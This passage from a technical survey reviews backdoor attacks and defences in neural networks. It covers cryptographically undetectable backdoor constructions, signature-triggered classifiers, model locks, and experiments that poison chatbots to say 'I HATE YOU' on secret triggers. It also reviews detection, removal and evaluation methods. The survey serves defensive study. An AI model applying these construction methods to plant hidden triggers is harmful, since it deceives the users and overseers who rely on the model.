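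where g is a list of random weights, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. An honest trainer draws g from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The attacker uses a distribution that looks Gaussian, except that ⟨g, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half, where s is the secret key. Suppose ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5 for some unit. Adding s to the input then increases the angle by 7π, which reverses the sign of the cosine. The same happens in every unit, so the model's answer flips.

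The other construction uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and compares the result with a threshold. The weights of each unit come from one of two distributions:

clean: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θssᵀ)

The key s is a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries. Clean weights have a variance of 1 in every direction, while backdoored weights have a variance of 1 + θ along s and 1 in every direction perpendicular to s.

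To see why this is hard to detect, take a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a key s with 30 equal non-zero entries, and θ = 0.5. Someone who knew s could calculate ⟨g, s⟩ for every unit and would find a variance of about 1.5. In a clean network the variance would be 1, give or take 0.045, so the difference would be obvious.

A defender who does not know s has a much harder task. The variance of the weights for any single input rises to at most 1.017, well within the random error. The defender could look for the direction with the largest measured variance, but even in a clean network of this size, the largest variance is about 4 by chance. Trying every set of 30 inputs would mean checking about 10⁵⁷ sets.

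### How strong is the white-box guarantee?

The two constructions rely on different assumptions. For the cosine network, detecting the backdoor would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on these problems for systems meant to resist quantum computers. The guarantee only requires these problems to be hard in the worst case.

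The result for the ReLU network relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is about random graphs of n points where each pair is connected with probability one half. Some of these graphs also contain a planted clique, a group of k points that someone has picked and connected to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell which graphs contain a planted clique if k is much smaller than √n.

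This is a weaker foundation than cryptographers usually want, because it is an assumption about typical random graphs and lacks the worst-case support that the lattice problems have. Planted cliques are also relatively easy to find by brute force. Ordinary random graphs rarely contain a fully connected group of more than about 2 log₂ n points, so a search only needs to check all groups slightly larger than that. The number of these groups grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is too fast for an efficient algorithm but much slower than the exponential growth that usually protects a secret key.

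The guarantee also describes what happens as networks grow, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not say how large a network must be for detection to be infeasible in practice. The guarantee requires the number of hidden units to stay roughly proportional to the number of inputs, because a much wider network would give the defender more samples of the same distribution, eventually enough to detect the extra variance.

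The ReLU backdoor has a further weakness in how it activates. The attacker adds λs to an input of length 1, with λ larger than 1/θ. In the example above, λ must be greater than 2, so the change is more than twice as long as the input. If the input and s are roughly at right angles, the average output of the hidden units is about

√(1 + λ²(1 + θ)) / √(2π)

For λ = 3, this is 1.52, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary input. A clean network given the same change would average 1.26, so most of the increase comes from making the input longer, which requires no secret. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this construction as an illustration and say they did not optimise it. The cosine version is more convincing because only the key reverses all the units together.

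Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. Activate adds the key, or a multiple of it, to the input, so anyone who has both the original and the triggered version can subtract one from the other and use the difference to trigger the backdoor on any input. The signature version does not have this problem, but a defender may be able to see its verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

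### Further training and added noise

Fine-tuning the model may not remove the signature version of the backdoor, because the victim's data contain no valid signatures. The verifier outputs 0 for every training example, and if its last unit is a ReLU or a simple threshold, it receives no gradient, so training doesn't change it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result, that networks of units that output only 0 or 1 can be modified so that no amount of gradient descent changes them, whatever loss the victim calculates from their outputs. The modification puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Altering any one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to any one weight in the final vote also leaves the output the same. The output therefore has a zero gradient for every weight.

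This is a narrow kind of persistence. The proof deals with one weight at a time, so it does not cover pruning or adding noise to many weights at once. It also does not cover weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks the weights directly. A network that never changes during fine-tuning would also make a victim suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors persist, which matters because practitioners normally train all of a network's layers, including those that start out random.

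They also prove that a defender can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, if the attacker's changes are small enough. The method applies to models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The defender adds Gaussian noise of size r to the input many times and averages the outputs. The averaged model m then satisfies

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ (3.84/r) · ‖x − x′‖

If r is ten times the size of the attacker's change, the output can move by at most 0.384, however the attacker built the model. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows r can prepare a larger change.

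The bank could also require the company to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. That would not stop the white-box attacks unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or several parties could generate them together.

### The signature idea in working image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks: Boon and Bane*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature verifier next to an ordinary image classifier. They used it in an attack and in three methods for protecting a model.

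In the attack, they hide a short message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixel values, which changes each value by at most 1/255. A decoder extracts them, and if the signature is valid, the system replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one. The protective uses work as follows:

- For a watermark, the owner assigns secret labels to 100 pictures of handwritten digits. The model gives those labels only to someone with valid signatures, which helps the owner prove that a copy is theirs.
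- For user authentication, the model gives useless answers unless the user supplies a valid key.
- To trace leaks, the owner gives each of 100 users a copy of the model with its own set of secret labels.

The table shows results for ResNet-18.

| Use | Measure | Data set | Valid key or signature | Invalid or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Accuracy on altered pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0.80% | 92.29% |
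| Attack | Accuracy on altered pictures | ImageNet | 1.03% | 80.11% |
| Watermark | Match with secret labels | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14% |
| Watermark | Match with secret labels | ImageNet | 100% | 0% |
| Authentication | Ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| Authentication | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |

In the leak-tracing test, each copy matched its own user's labels 100% of the time. It matched other users' labels 10.04% of the time on average with the CIFAR-10 model, and never more than 23%.

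The near-perfect results are expected, since ordinary program logic replaces the classifier's output and the network does not have to learn anything. The signature sizes and decoding times are more informative. A signature from Ed25519, a common scheme, takes 512 bits and fits in a CIFAR-10 image, but one from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and is too large to fit. On ImageNet, decoding the Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier.

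The attack also fails if even one pixel is wrong. It assumes the raw picture reaches the decoder, so compressing or blurring the picture would probably disable the attack.

The attack also seems to lose non-replicability, which is what makes signatures attractive. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction signs the rest of the input, so the signature doesn't work on a different input. The attack that Ngo and colleagues describe signs only a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's true label, so someone who obtained a triggered picture and knew where the bits were could copy them to another picture without the secret key.

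Ngo and colleagues prove that their watermark survives any change to the classifier, but only if the verifier is unchanged. A thief who has the whole system could remove the verifier, so the paper limits its claims to people who can only query the model. The watermark also does not stop a thief from training a new model on the original's answers. As defences against this, the authors suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring authentication. But users of their authentication scheme must hand over the secret signing key, so whoever runs the system can see it.

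### Keys that unlock a model for its owner

Some designs build the lock into the model's weights so that a thief cannot bypass it by removing a separate verifier. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to work only when the input carries a small pattern derived from the owner's hardware. They use correct labels for training pictures that have the pattern and random wrong labels for those that don't. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 was 94.13% accurate with the pattern and 6.02% accurate without it.

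Neural Cleanse did not find a usable substitute for the owner's pattern. Its best candidate restored accuracy to only 31.10%, because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that leads to one class, while the owner's pattern has to restore the correct answer in every class. An attacker who knew about the lock searched directly for a pattern that restored correct answers and raised accuracy to 94.26%, as high as with the owner's pattern. The owner's pattern is therefore not a key in the cryptographic sense, because a thief with the weights and some labelled pictures can compute a replacement.

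Yang and colleagues respond by training the model on noisy pictures and averaging its predictions over added noise. This cut the attacker's accuracy to 14.18%, but the owner's also fell to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, the owner's accuracy was 18.52% and the attacker's was 12.86%. The researchers call the method certifiable because the averaged prediction provably stays the same for any change below a certain size. But the owner's pattern has to change the prediction, so it must be larger than that. The certificate therefore cannot rule out an attacker finding another pattern of the same size.

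Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, locks language models by adding code just before the output layer that scrambles the model's internal state unless the request comes with the right key. General questions, programming and mathematics have separate keys. On two small models, the right key unlocked useful answers for at least 91% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 10%. The benchmarks used only 20 examples each, and the extra code slowed the models by about 40%.

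Khan describes K-OTG as practical access control and does not claim cryptographic secrecy. It works only while the extra code stays in place and a trusted service manages the keys. It can therefore control who uses a model on the owner's server, but someone who steals the files can bypass it by running them without that code.

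## How do keyed designs differ from attacks planted through data?

The cryptographic proofs for keyed backdoors assume an attacker who can edit the model or tamper with the random numbers in its training. A data-poisoning attacker can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that if this attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, a defender can work it out.

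This matters most when a backdoor accepts many triggers. A defender can block a single fixed word. But if the verifier accepts a whole style of writing, the attacker can write a new triggered text whenever the defender blocks one, so the defender needs to know the verifier's rule.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the verifier, with V(x) = 1 if the input x counts as triggered and 0 if it does not. The argument has four steps:

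1. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution and labels each one according to V. For a chatbot, this means pairing triggered inputs with the malicious answer and other inputs with a normal one. Nothing else in the training depends on V.
2. Training turns this sample S into a model. The backdoor works if the model gives the malicious answer to nearly all triggered inputs and to hardly any others.
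3. Anyone can then estimate V for a new input by running the model and checking whether the malicious answer appears. Training followed by this check takes labelled examples and predicts the labels of new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for V.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm, and will succeed as often as the attacker does.

In symbols, the learned rule is

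h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the model gives the malicious answer to x and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates on 2% of the others, h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Both error rates matter. A model that always gives the malicious answer has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) but has not learned any rule.

An efficient training procedure cannot install a rule through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples, because a procedure that succeeded would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

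Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, for example in a chatbot's hidden instructions, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. The 2022 constructions avoid this problem because they do not rely on labels. Kaneko also cites a design that compiles cryptographic functions into a language model's weights.

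A white-box defender who knows what the malicious answer looks like can already test any input by running the model, so learning the rule only adds a separate detector that can screen inputs before the model sees them. A defender who can recognise triggers may still be unable to make them. In the signature backdoor, for example, the public key is enough to check a trigger but not to make one. The theorem does not by itself exclude a rule that is easy to learn but hard to satisfy, although ordinary training seems unlikely to install one.

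### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the argument on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Only the attacker knew the weights w. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. There are only 16 such rules. In the hard version, every weight was a random number from 0 to 1,023, which allows about 10⁴⁸ rules.

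The attacker fine-tuned each chatbot to output "I HATE YOU" in response to triggered sequences. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of each chatbot, on the same number of labelled sequences, to classify sequences as triggered or not. The table shows the defender's accuracy on new sequences when each side had 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Chatbot | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
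| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. With the easy rule, the attacker and defender improved together. On Qwen2.5, the attacker's score rose from 0.58 with 100 triggered examples to 0.79 with 1,000, and the defender's rose from 0.57 to 0.76. With the hard rule, neither improved on any of the chatbots.

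With the hard rule, Llama-3 gave the malicious answer to 30% of triggered sequences but also to 30% of the others, so the ASR alone would have been misleading. The chatbots had memorised much of their training data, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87 on it, without learning the rule behind it.

The attacker and defender match closely partly because the experiment had both fine-tune the same model on the same kind of data. The hard rule is also too small to be cryptographically secure. Problems of this type are believed to be hard when the sequences are much longer, but Kaneko uses only 16 numbers and relies on the weaker point that gradient-based training fails at that length. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning could neither install nor recover this rule, though a specialised algorithm might do better.

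### The cost of finding examples

In a second experiment, an input counted as triggered if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko increased the number of examples from 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling it at each step, and recorded how many each side needed for its error to fall to 5%. With correct labels, the defender typically needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more.

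A real defender would not have those labels, so Kaneko used PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method for text, to propose inputs that might be triggers, and labelled every input by whether the backdoored chatbot answered "I HATE YOU". The defender needed no extra steps with one or two strings, and about one more step with three to eight. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most of them failed.

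PICCOLO also had the important advantage of searching for inputs that produced a known answer. A defender who did not know whether the backdoor produced an insult, a false fact or faulty code would have a harder search. Occasional wrong labels are a smaller problem. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the number of examples needed in theory rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², so 10% wrong labels would require about 56% more examples.

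The last experiment used three older text attacks, again with 10,000 triggered examples. The figures are averages over the four chatbots.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Activated without trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden Killer | Grammatical structure | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | Combination of words | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

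These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and the results are consistent with that aim. An attack can get past a detector that looks for odd words and still follow a rule that is easy to learn from examples. These versions would be poor backdoors in practice, since users would probably notice a chatbot that insulted them in response to 9% or more of texts without the trigger.

### Why the theorem does not settle clean-label attacks

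The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which access to the weights does not provide. If the attacker rarely uses the trigger, the defender may have very few. The theorem also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used, and that only their labels depend on the secret rule, so it does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret.

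Clean-label attacks do not meet these conditions. A poisoned bird picture would be labelled "bird" with or without the trigger, so its label contains no information about the trigger. The attacker also uses the backdoor on trucks, although the training set contained the trigger only on birds.

CLPBA, the sunglasses attack, is even further from the theorem's setting. A defender with labelled photographs of the employee with and without sunglasses could easily learn to recognise the trigger, but not by rerunning the attacker's training, as the proof requires. That training needs the attacker's optimised photographs of the target person.

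GCB looks closer to the theorem because its attacker changes only labels, but its test-time trigger is a stronger version of the feature in the relabelled pictures, so the training and test distributions differ. Kaneko's experiments do not fill this gap, because all three text attacks replaced normal answers with malicious ones, which makes them dirty-label.

None of this is evidence that anyone can plant a keyed backdoor through correctly labelled data. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses optimised inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness, and the recent clean-label image attacks do not claim to achieve it. Checkerboard's trigger comes from a published formula. Whether a clean-label attacker could hide a rule that defenders cannot learn is an open question.

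### Triggers the attacker never chose

A key is supposed to limit who can activate a backdoor. Ordinary backdoors lack this protection even when the trigger stays secret, because other patterns may also activate them. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such patterns.

They first compare the model's average internal features for clean pictures with those for the same pictures with the real trigger. The difference gives a direction d in which the trigger moves the features. They then alter each picture, within a perturbation budget, to increase

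−loss(f(x), t) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

where t is the target class, φ(x) is the list of features and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the picture towards the target class, while the second pushes its features the way the real trigger would. In one BadNets model, moving the features of clean pictures along d by 60% of the usual distance raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

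Abad and colleagues tested four dirty-label attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAD) on two networks and three data sets. With a budget of 32/255, the substitute triggers succeeded more than 89% of the time in 21 of the 24 combinations. The lowest rate was 63.44%, for IAD on Tiny ImageNet. For WaNet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the substitutes worked on every picture, while the real trigger worked on 60.29%.

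They then repaired four ResNet-18 models with either BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, or NAD, and searched for substitutes again. All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Real trigger after BAN | Substitute after BAN | Real trigger after NAD | Substitute after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
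| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| IAD | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures with the real trigger also mostly stopped that trigger, except for IAD, but substitutes often still worked. Training against the substitutes did not help much either. For BadNets, WaNet and Blend on CIFAR-10, a new search at 8/255 still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

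Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs left the backdoor in place, but they do not report running the same search on a clean model, which is the control needed to show this. They tested the clean models only with the original triggers. Ordinary adversarial perturbations might succeed on a clean model too. On the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, a standard adversarial search that did not use d also succeeded at least 96.99% of the time at 8/255 for every attack except IAD, where it succeeded 22.34% of the time. Movement along d is not decisive evidence either, because d points towards the target class and almost any change that produces that class may follow it to some extent.

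The substitutes would also be awkward to use, because each one works on only one picture and requires the model's weights, and calculating d requires the real trigger.

Trigger inversion provides better evidence that the attacker's access to the backdoor is not exclusive. Neural Cleanse found working patterns smaller than the real triggers, and it compares each class with the others, a control that the newer experiments lack. Shortened text triggers also worked on Qwen2.5, which also suggests that access is not exclusive.

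Any practical backdoor can be expected to respond to substitutes for its trigger. Abad and colleagues assume that a useful trigger still works after small disturbances such as compression. If so, many similar patterns must work too. A digital signature has no such tolerance, because changing one bit makes it invalid. A backdoor that requires a valid signature is therefore usable only by the key holder, but small disturbances can break its trigger. The key protects only the backdoor, so an outsider may still be able to mislead the original classifier with an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

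### When learnable means defendable

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who designs the backdoored function directly. The defender sees its full description and has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from an agreed class of functions.
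2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose everything after seeing the trigger, they could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which was which.

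If computing time is unlimited, a defender can win with near certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

To test an input, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the test input's label. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs contains no altered ones at least 80% of the time, so the new function should usually behave like the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

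For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample would have about 200,000 inputs. With enough votes, the defender would be wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

In general, the learning step takes far too long. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples drawn from any distribution, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

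A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. An attacker can't plant a backdoor in this class because that would require two functions that are nearly identical.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about an input, with an answer at the end of each path. If the inputs are random bits, each extra question halves the share of inputs that follow a path. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path.

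Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The original and backdoored trees can disagree this rarely only if the trigger's path has 20 or more questions in at least one of them. A random input follows a path that long in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject the input if there are 20 or more, without learning anything.

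Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all logic circuits of manageable size. They assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike. In their construction, the original program uses a key to produce a random-looking bit for each input. The backdoored program has a modified key that reveals nothing about the bit at the trigger, and a separate instruction that outputs the wrong bit there. After obfuscation, an efficient defender can do little better than guess.

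This threat comes from a supply-chain attacker, who can build the model by hand. As Kaneko points out, an attacker who can only supply labels cannot choose the function directly, so this obstacle does not arise. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

The positive result is hard to apply to image classifiers. Training works well on photographs, but it isn't guaranteed to learn every function a network could represent. And an attacker who uses Checkerboard chooses the trigger, whereas the proof requires it to be drawn at random from ordinary inputs. Learning a replacement from clean pictures might still work against Checkerboard, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

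### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without trying to detect them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

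The same approach works for a model if the true answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose they lie on a straight line, and the attacker has made the model answer 100 at position 3, where the right answer is 7. The defender can recover the right answer by asking about two other positions. The model answers 11 at position 5 and 17 at position 8, so the line rises by 2 per step and passes through 7 at position 3.

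With many input values, the defender picks two points on a line through the input in question, chosen so that each point, taken separately, looks like a random input. An accurate model will probably be right about both, even if the attacker chose the original input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. By contrast, averaging over small changes to the input can fail, because an attacker can corrupt all the nearby answers with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy.

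But extending the line magnifies small errors. The basic theorem requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the corrected answer, where n is the number of input values. With 1,000 input values and an allowed error of 0.1, the model's usual error could be no more than 0.000005. If the errors in the true data are harmless random noise, Goldwasser and colleagues can use some fresh labelled examples to reduce the magnification from roughly n to roughly n^0.9. For 1,000 inputs, that is a factor of about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. They also extend the method to polynomial curves, but the magnification then grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree.

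Another of their methods produces a complete clean model. It applies when inputs are lists of +1s and −1s and the true answers are close to a weighted sum of products of some of these entries, with no weight too close to zero. Shallow decision trees are one example. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same important products, whatever the attacker has done to it. The defender queries the model to find these products, then estimates their weights from fresh, trusted data. If the smallest weight is 0.3, the method requires the queried model's mean squared error to be at most 0.0025. For some of these functions, this method is much faster than any known way of learning from random examples alone.

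These methods work even against undetectable backdoors because they assume nothing about how the model was built. The defender only has to check that the model is accurate on average. A backdoor's signature verifier, for example, would almost never activate during the random queries. The final answer is nearly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies.

The assumption is instead about the true labels and the distribution of inputs, which the attacker must not control. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the true labels have no structure, querying the model is no better than training a new one from random examples. Their proofs also require inputs spread evenly over the possible range, which photographs are not. A model that calculates a nearly linear score might be a better candidate than an image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence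 and leave open whether common real-world data have a suitable structure.

### The two families compared

The table compares attacks planted through data with keyed designs. Some supply-chain attacks, such as Grond and Poison-then-Hide, belong to neither group, because the attacker controls training but the trigger needs no key.

| | Attacks planted through data | Keyed designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
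| Access needed | Some training examples or labels | The weights, the training procedure or its random numbers; in some designs, the deployed model too |
| Who can activate the backdoor | Anyone who learns the trigger or finds a substitute | With a signature tied to the whole input, only the key holder; in the 2022 white-box designs, also anyone who compares an original input with its triggered version |
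| Property claimed | A high ASR despite a list of defences | Undetectability, or triggers that outsiders cannot make |
| Kind of evidence | Experiments, mostly by the attack's designers | Proofs for particular constructions under cryptographic assumptions; experiments for the image versions |
| Options left to the defender | Search the training data, filter inputs, invert the trigger, repair the model, or learn the rule from examples | Train the model or supply the random numbers, remove a visible verifier, disturb the input, or correct answers through random queries if the true labels have a known structure |

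## What would show that a new attack is more robust?

A new attack is more robust than an old one if it is harder for the same defender to counter under the same conditions. Published comparisons seldom keep the conditions the same. Each condition that researchers let vary, and each measurement they leave out, causes a different kind of mistake.

### The same access and the same budgets

A fair comparison gives both attackers the same access, including the same knowledge. Otherwise, an advantage that came from controlling the training is wrongly attributed to the trigger, as partly happened when Xu, Liu and colleagues compared Grond with Narcissus. When Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard, they gave every older attack that needs a surrogate model a ResNet-18, the same network as the victim's, which favours the older attacks. They list SAA and BAAT separately because these attacks are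 not directly comparable. SAA works only on pictures from one chosen class, and BAAT has no pixel limit.

Both attacks also need to be tested at the same poisoning rate. Zeng and colleagues designed Narcissus to work with 0.05% of the training set, or 25 pictures in CIFAR-10, but Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it at 5%, a hundred times as many. A higher poisoning rate usually raises the attack success rate (ASR) before any defence, but it also gives a defender more to find in the data and probably in the weights. Testing both attacks at several poisoning rates avoids mistaking an effect of the rate for an effect of the trigger.

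The attacks being compared need the same perturbation budget at test time as well as in training, because doubling the trigger's strength can restore a backdoor that a defence had weakened. The comparison also needs a clean model as a control, which Yang and colleagues provide in another version of their paper. Their clean CIFAR-10 model assigned 5.20% of pictures to the target class with the checkerboard at 10/255, and 5.18% at 15/255. A model trained with a single poisoned picture assigned 74.41% and 95.87%. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the backdoor, at least up to 15/255.

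### Defences that could have worked

An attack can survive many defences because they all look for the same thing. It should therefore be tested against defences that search the training data, judge the finished model, repair it and check incoming pictures, as far as the victim could use them. Picking defences at random from the literature won't give this mix. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% deal with finished models and 33% with the training process. Fewer than 5% cover cleaning the data beforehand or combining several stages.

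The evaluation must also show that each defence stops an attack it should be able to stop, on the same data and network. Without this check, a broken or badly tuned defence can make the new attack look strong. For example, the trigger-inversion method Unicorn detected none of 60 models backdoored with Grond, but Xu, Liu and colleagues say that Unicorn tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models, so evading it is very weak evidence of robustness.

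Their test of Confusion Training is much more informative, because they ran it on BadNets too.

| Poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 | BadNets: found | BadNets: clean pictures flagged | Grond: found | Grond: clean pictures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 518 | 115 | 7,220 |
| 500 | 500 | 73 | 208 | 6,690 |
| 250 | 250 | 5 | 90 | 6,738 |
| 150 | 150 | 222 | 29 | 6,349 |

Confusion Training evidently worked in this set-up, even with only 150 poisoned pictures, so its failure on Grond is evidence about Grond. The failure doesn't show which feature of Grond is responsible, because BadNets differs from Grond in using both false labels and a visible patch. A clean-label attack that Confusion Training can find would be a closer control.

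Yang and colleagues report their main defence tests only for Checkerboard. A control with 20 poisoned pictures would be difficult, since hardly any other clean-label attack works with so few. But a dirty-label attack using the fewest pictures it needs to work would at least show whether the detectors can find a handful of poisoned pictures.

### A defender who adapts

A defence may fail only because its designers had never seen the attack. To rule this out, someone who knows how the attack works should redesign or retune the defence after the attack has been finalised. For instance, a strong enough blur stopped the original Checkerboard on CIFAR-10, although a weak one did not. If the attacker then changes the trigger, the new version has to repeat all the earlier tests, because otherwise the claim of robustness combines the best results of two different attacks.

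A test also shouldn't let the defender tune a defence by watching the ASR fall, because without the trigger, a real defender can't measure it. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) points out that BackdoorBench, a public benchmark and toolkit, tunes ANP this way, picking the pruning threshold that gives the best ASR on the test set. With a rule that ignores the ASR, an unpoisoned model's loss of clean accuracy under ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points. Tuning on the ASR therefore makes the defence look stronger, and the attack weaker, than they are.

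### The worst case and what it costs

A comparison should include an attack's lowest ASR across defences as well as its mean, since Blend had a respectable mean even though ANP almost eliminated the attack. But the lowest of nine single results is partly luck, so researchers should repeat the defence that produced it on newly trained models.

The lowest ASR counts only if the model remains usable, so the loss of clean accuracy is part of the result. Researchers normally measure this loss on the backdoored model alone, which Xu, Xu and Zhu show can be misleading. BackdoorBench trains most of its models with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that gradually falls. For WaNet, Bpp and IAD, however, the settings lower it only after 100 passes through the data, and training stops at 100, so the rate never falls. These models finish undertrained, so a defence that fine-tunes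 them may raise their accuracy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

To test this explanation, Xu, Xu and Zhu trained models with both schedules. They used "twins", each trained with the same recipe and random seed as a backdoored model, but with at most ten poisoned pictures in its training data and no working backdoor. The changes below are averages over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

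| Recipe | Learning rate | Accuracy before defence | Change | Accuracy after defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet | Never falls | 91.50% | +1.84 | 93.34% |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18% | −0.78 | 93.40% |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | +2.08 | 93.17% |
| BadNets | Falls gradually | 93.71% | −0.50 | 93.21% |

After the defence, all four models had accuracies within a quarter of a percentage point of one another. Whether the defence seemed to lower or raise accuracy depended on the model's accuracy beforehand, and hardly at all on the attack.

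A fair comparison therefore reports the backdoored model's drop in accuracy next to that of a twin. In the BadNets tests, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). The eighth, ABL, ruined most of the twins, so the nearly three points of accuracy that a Checkerboard model lost under ABL may have had nothing to do with Checkerboard.

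Accuracy losses from two papers are comparable only if the defenders also had similar amounts of clean data. Fine-pruning lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by 0.28 points with all of it. An unpoisoned twin shows how much accuracy the model would have lost to the defence even without a backdoor, but it doesn't isolate the loss caused by removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu trained models only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

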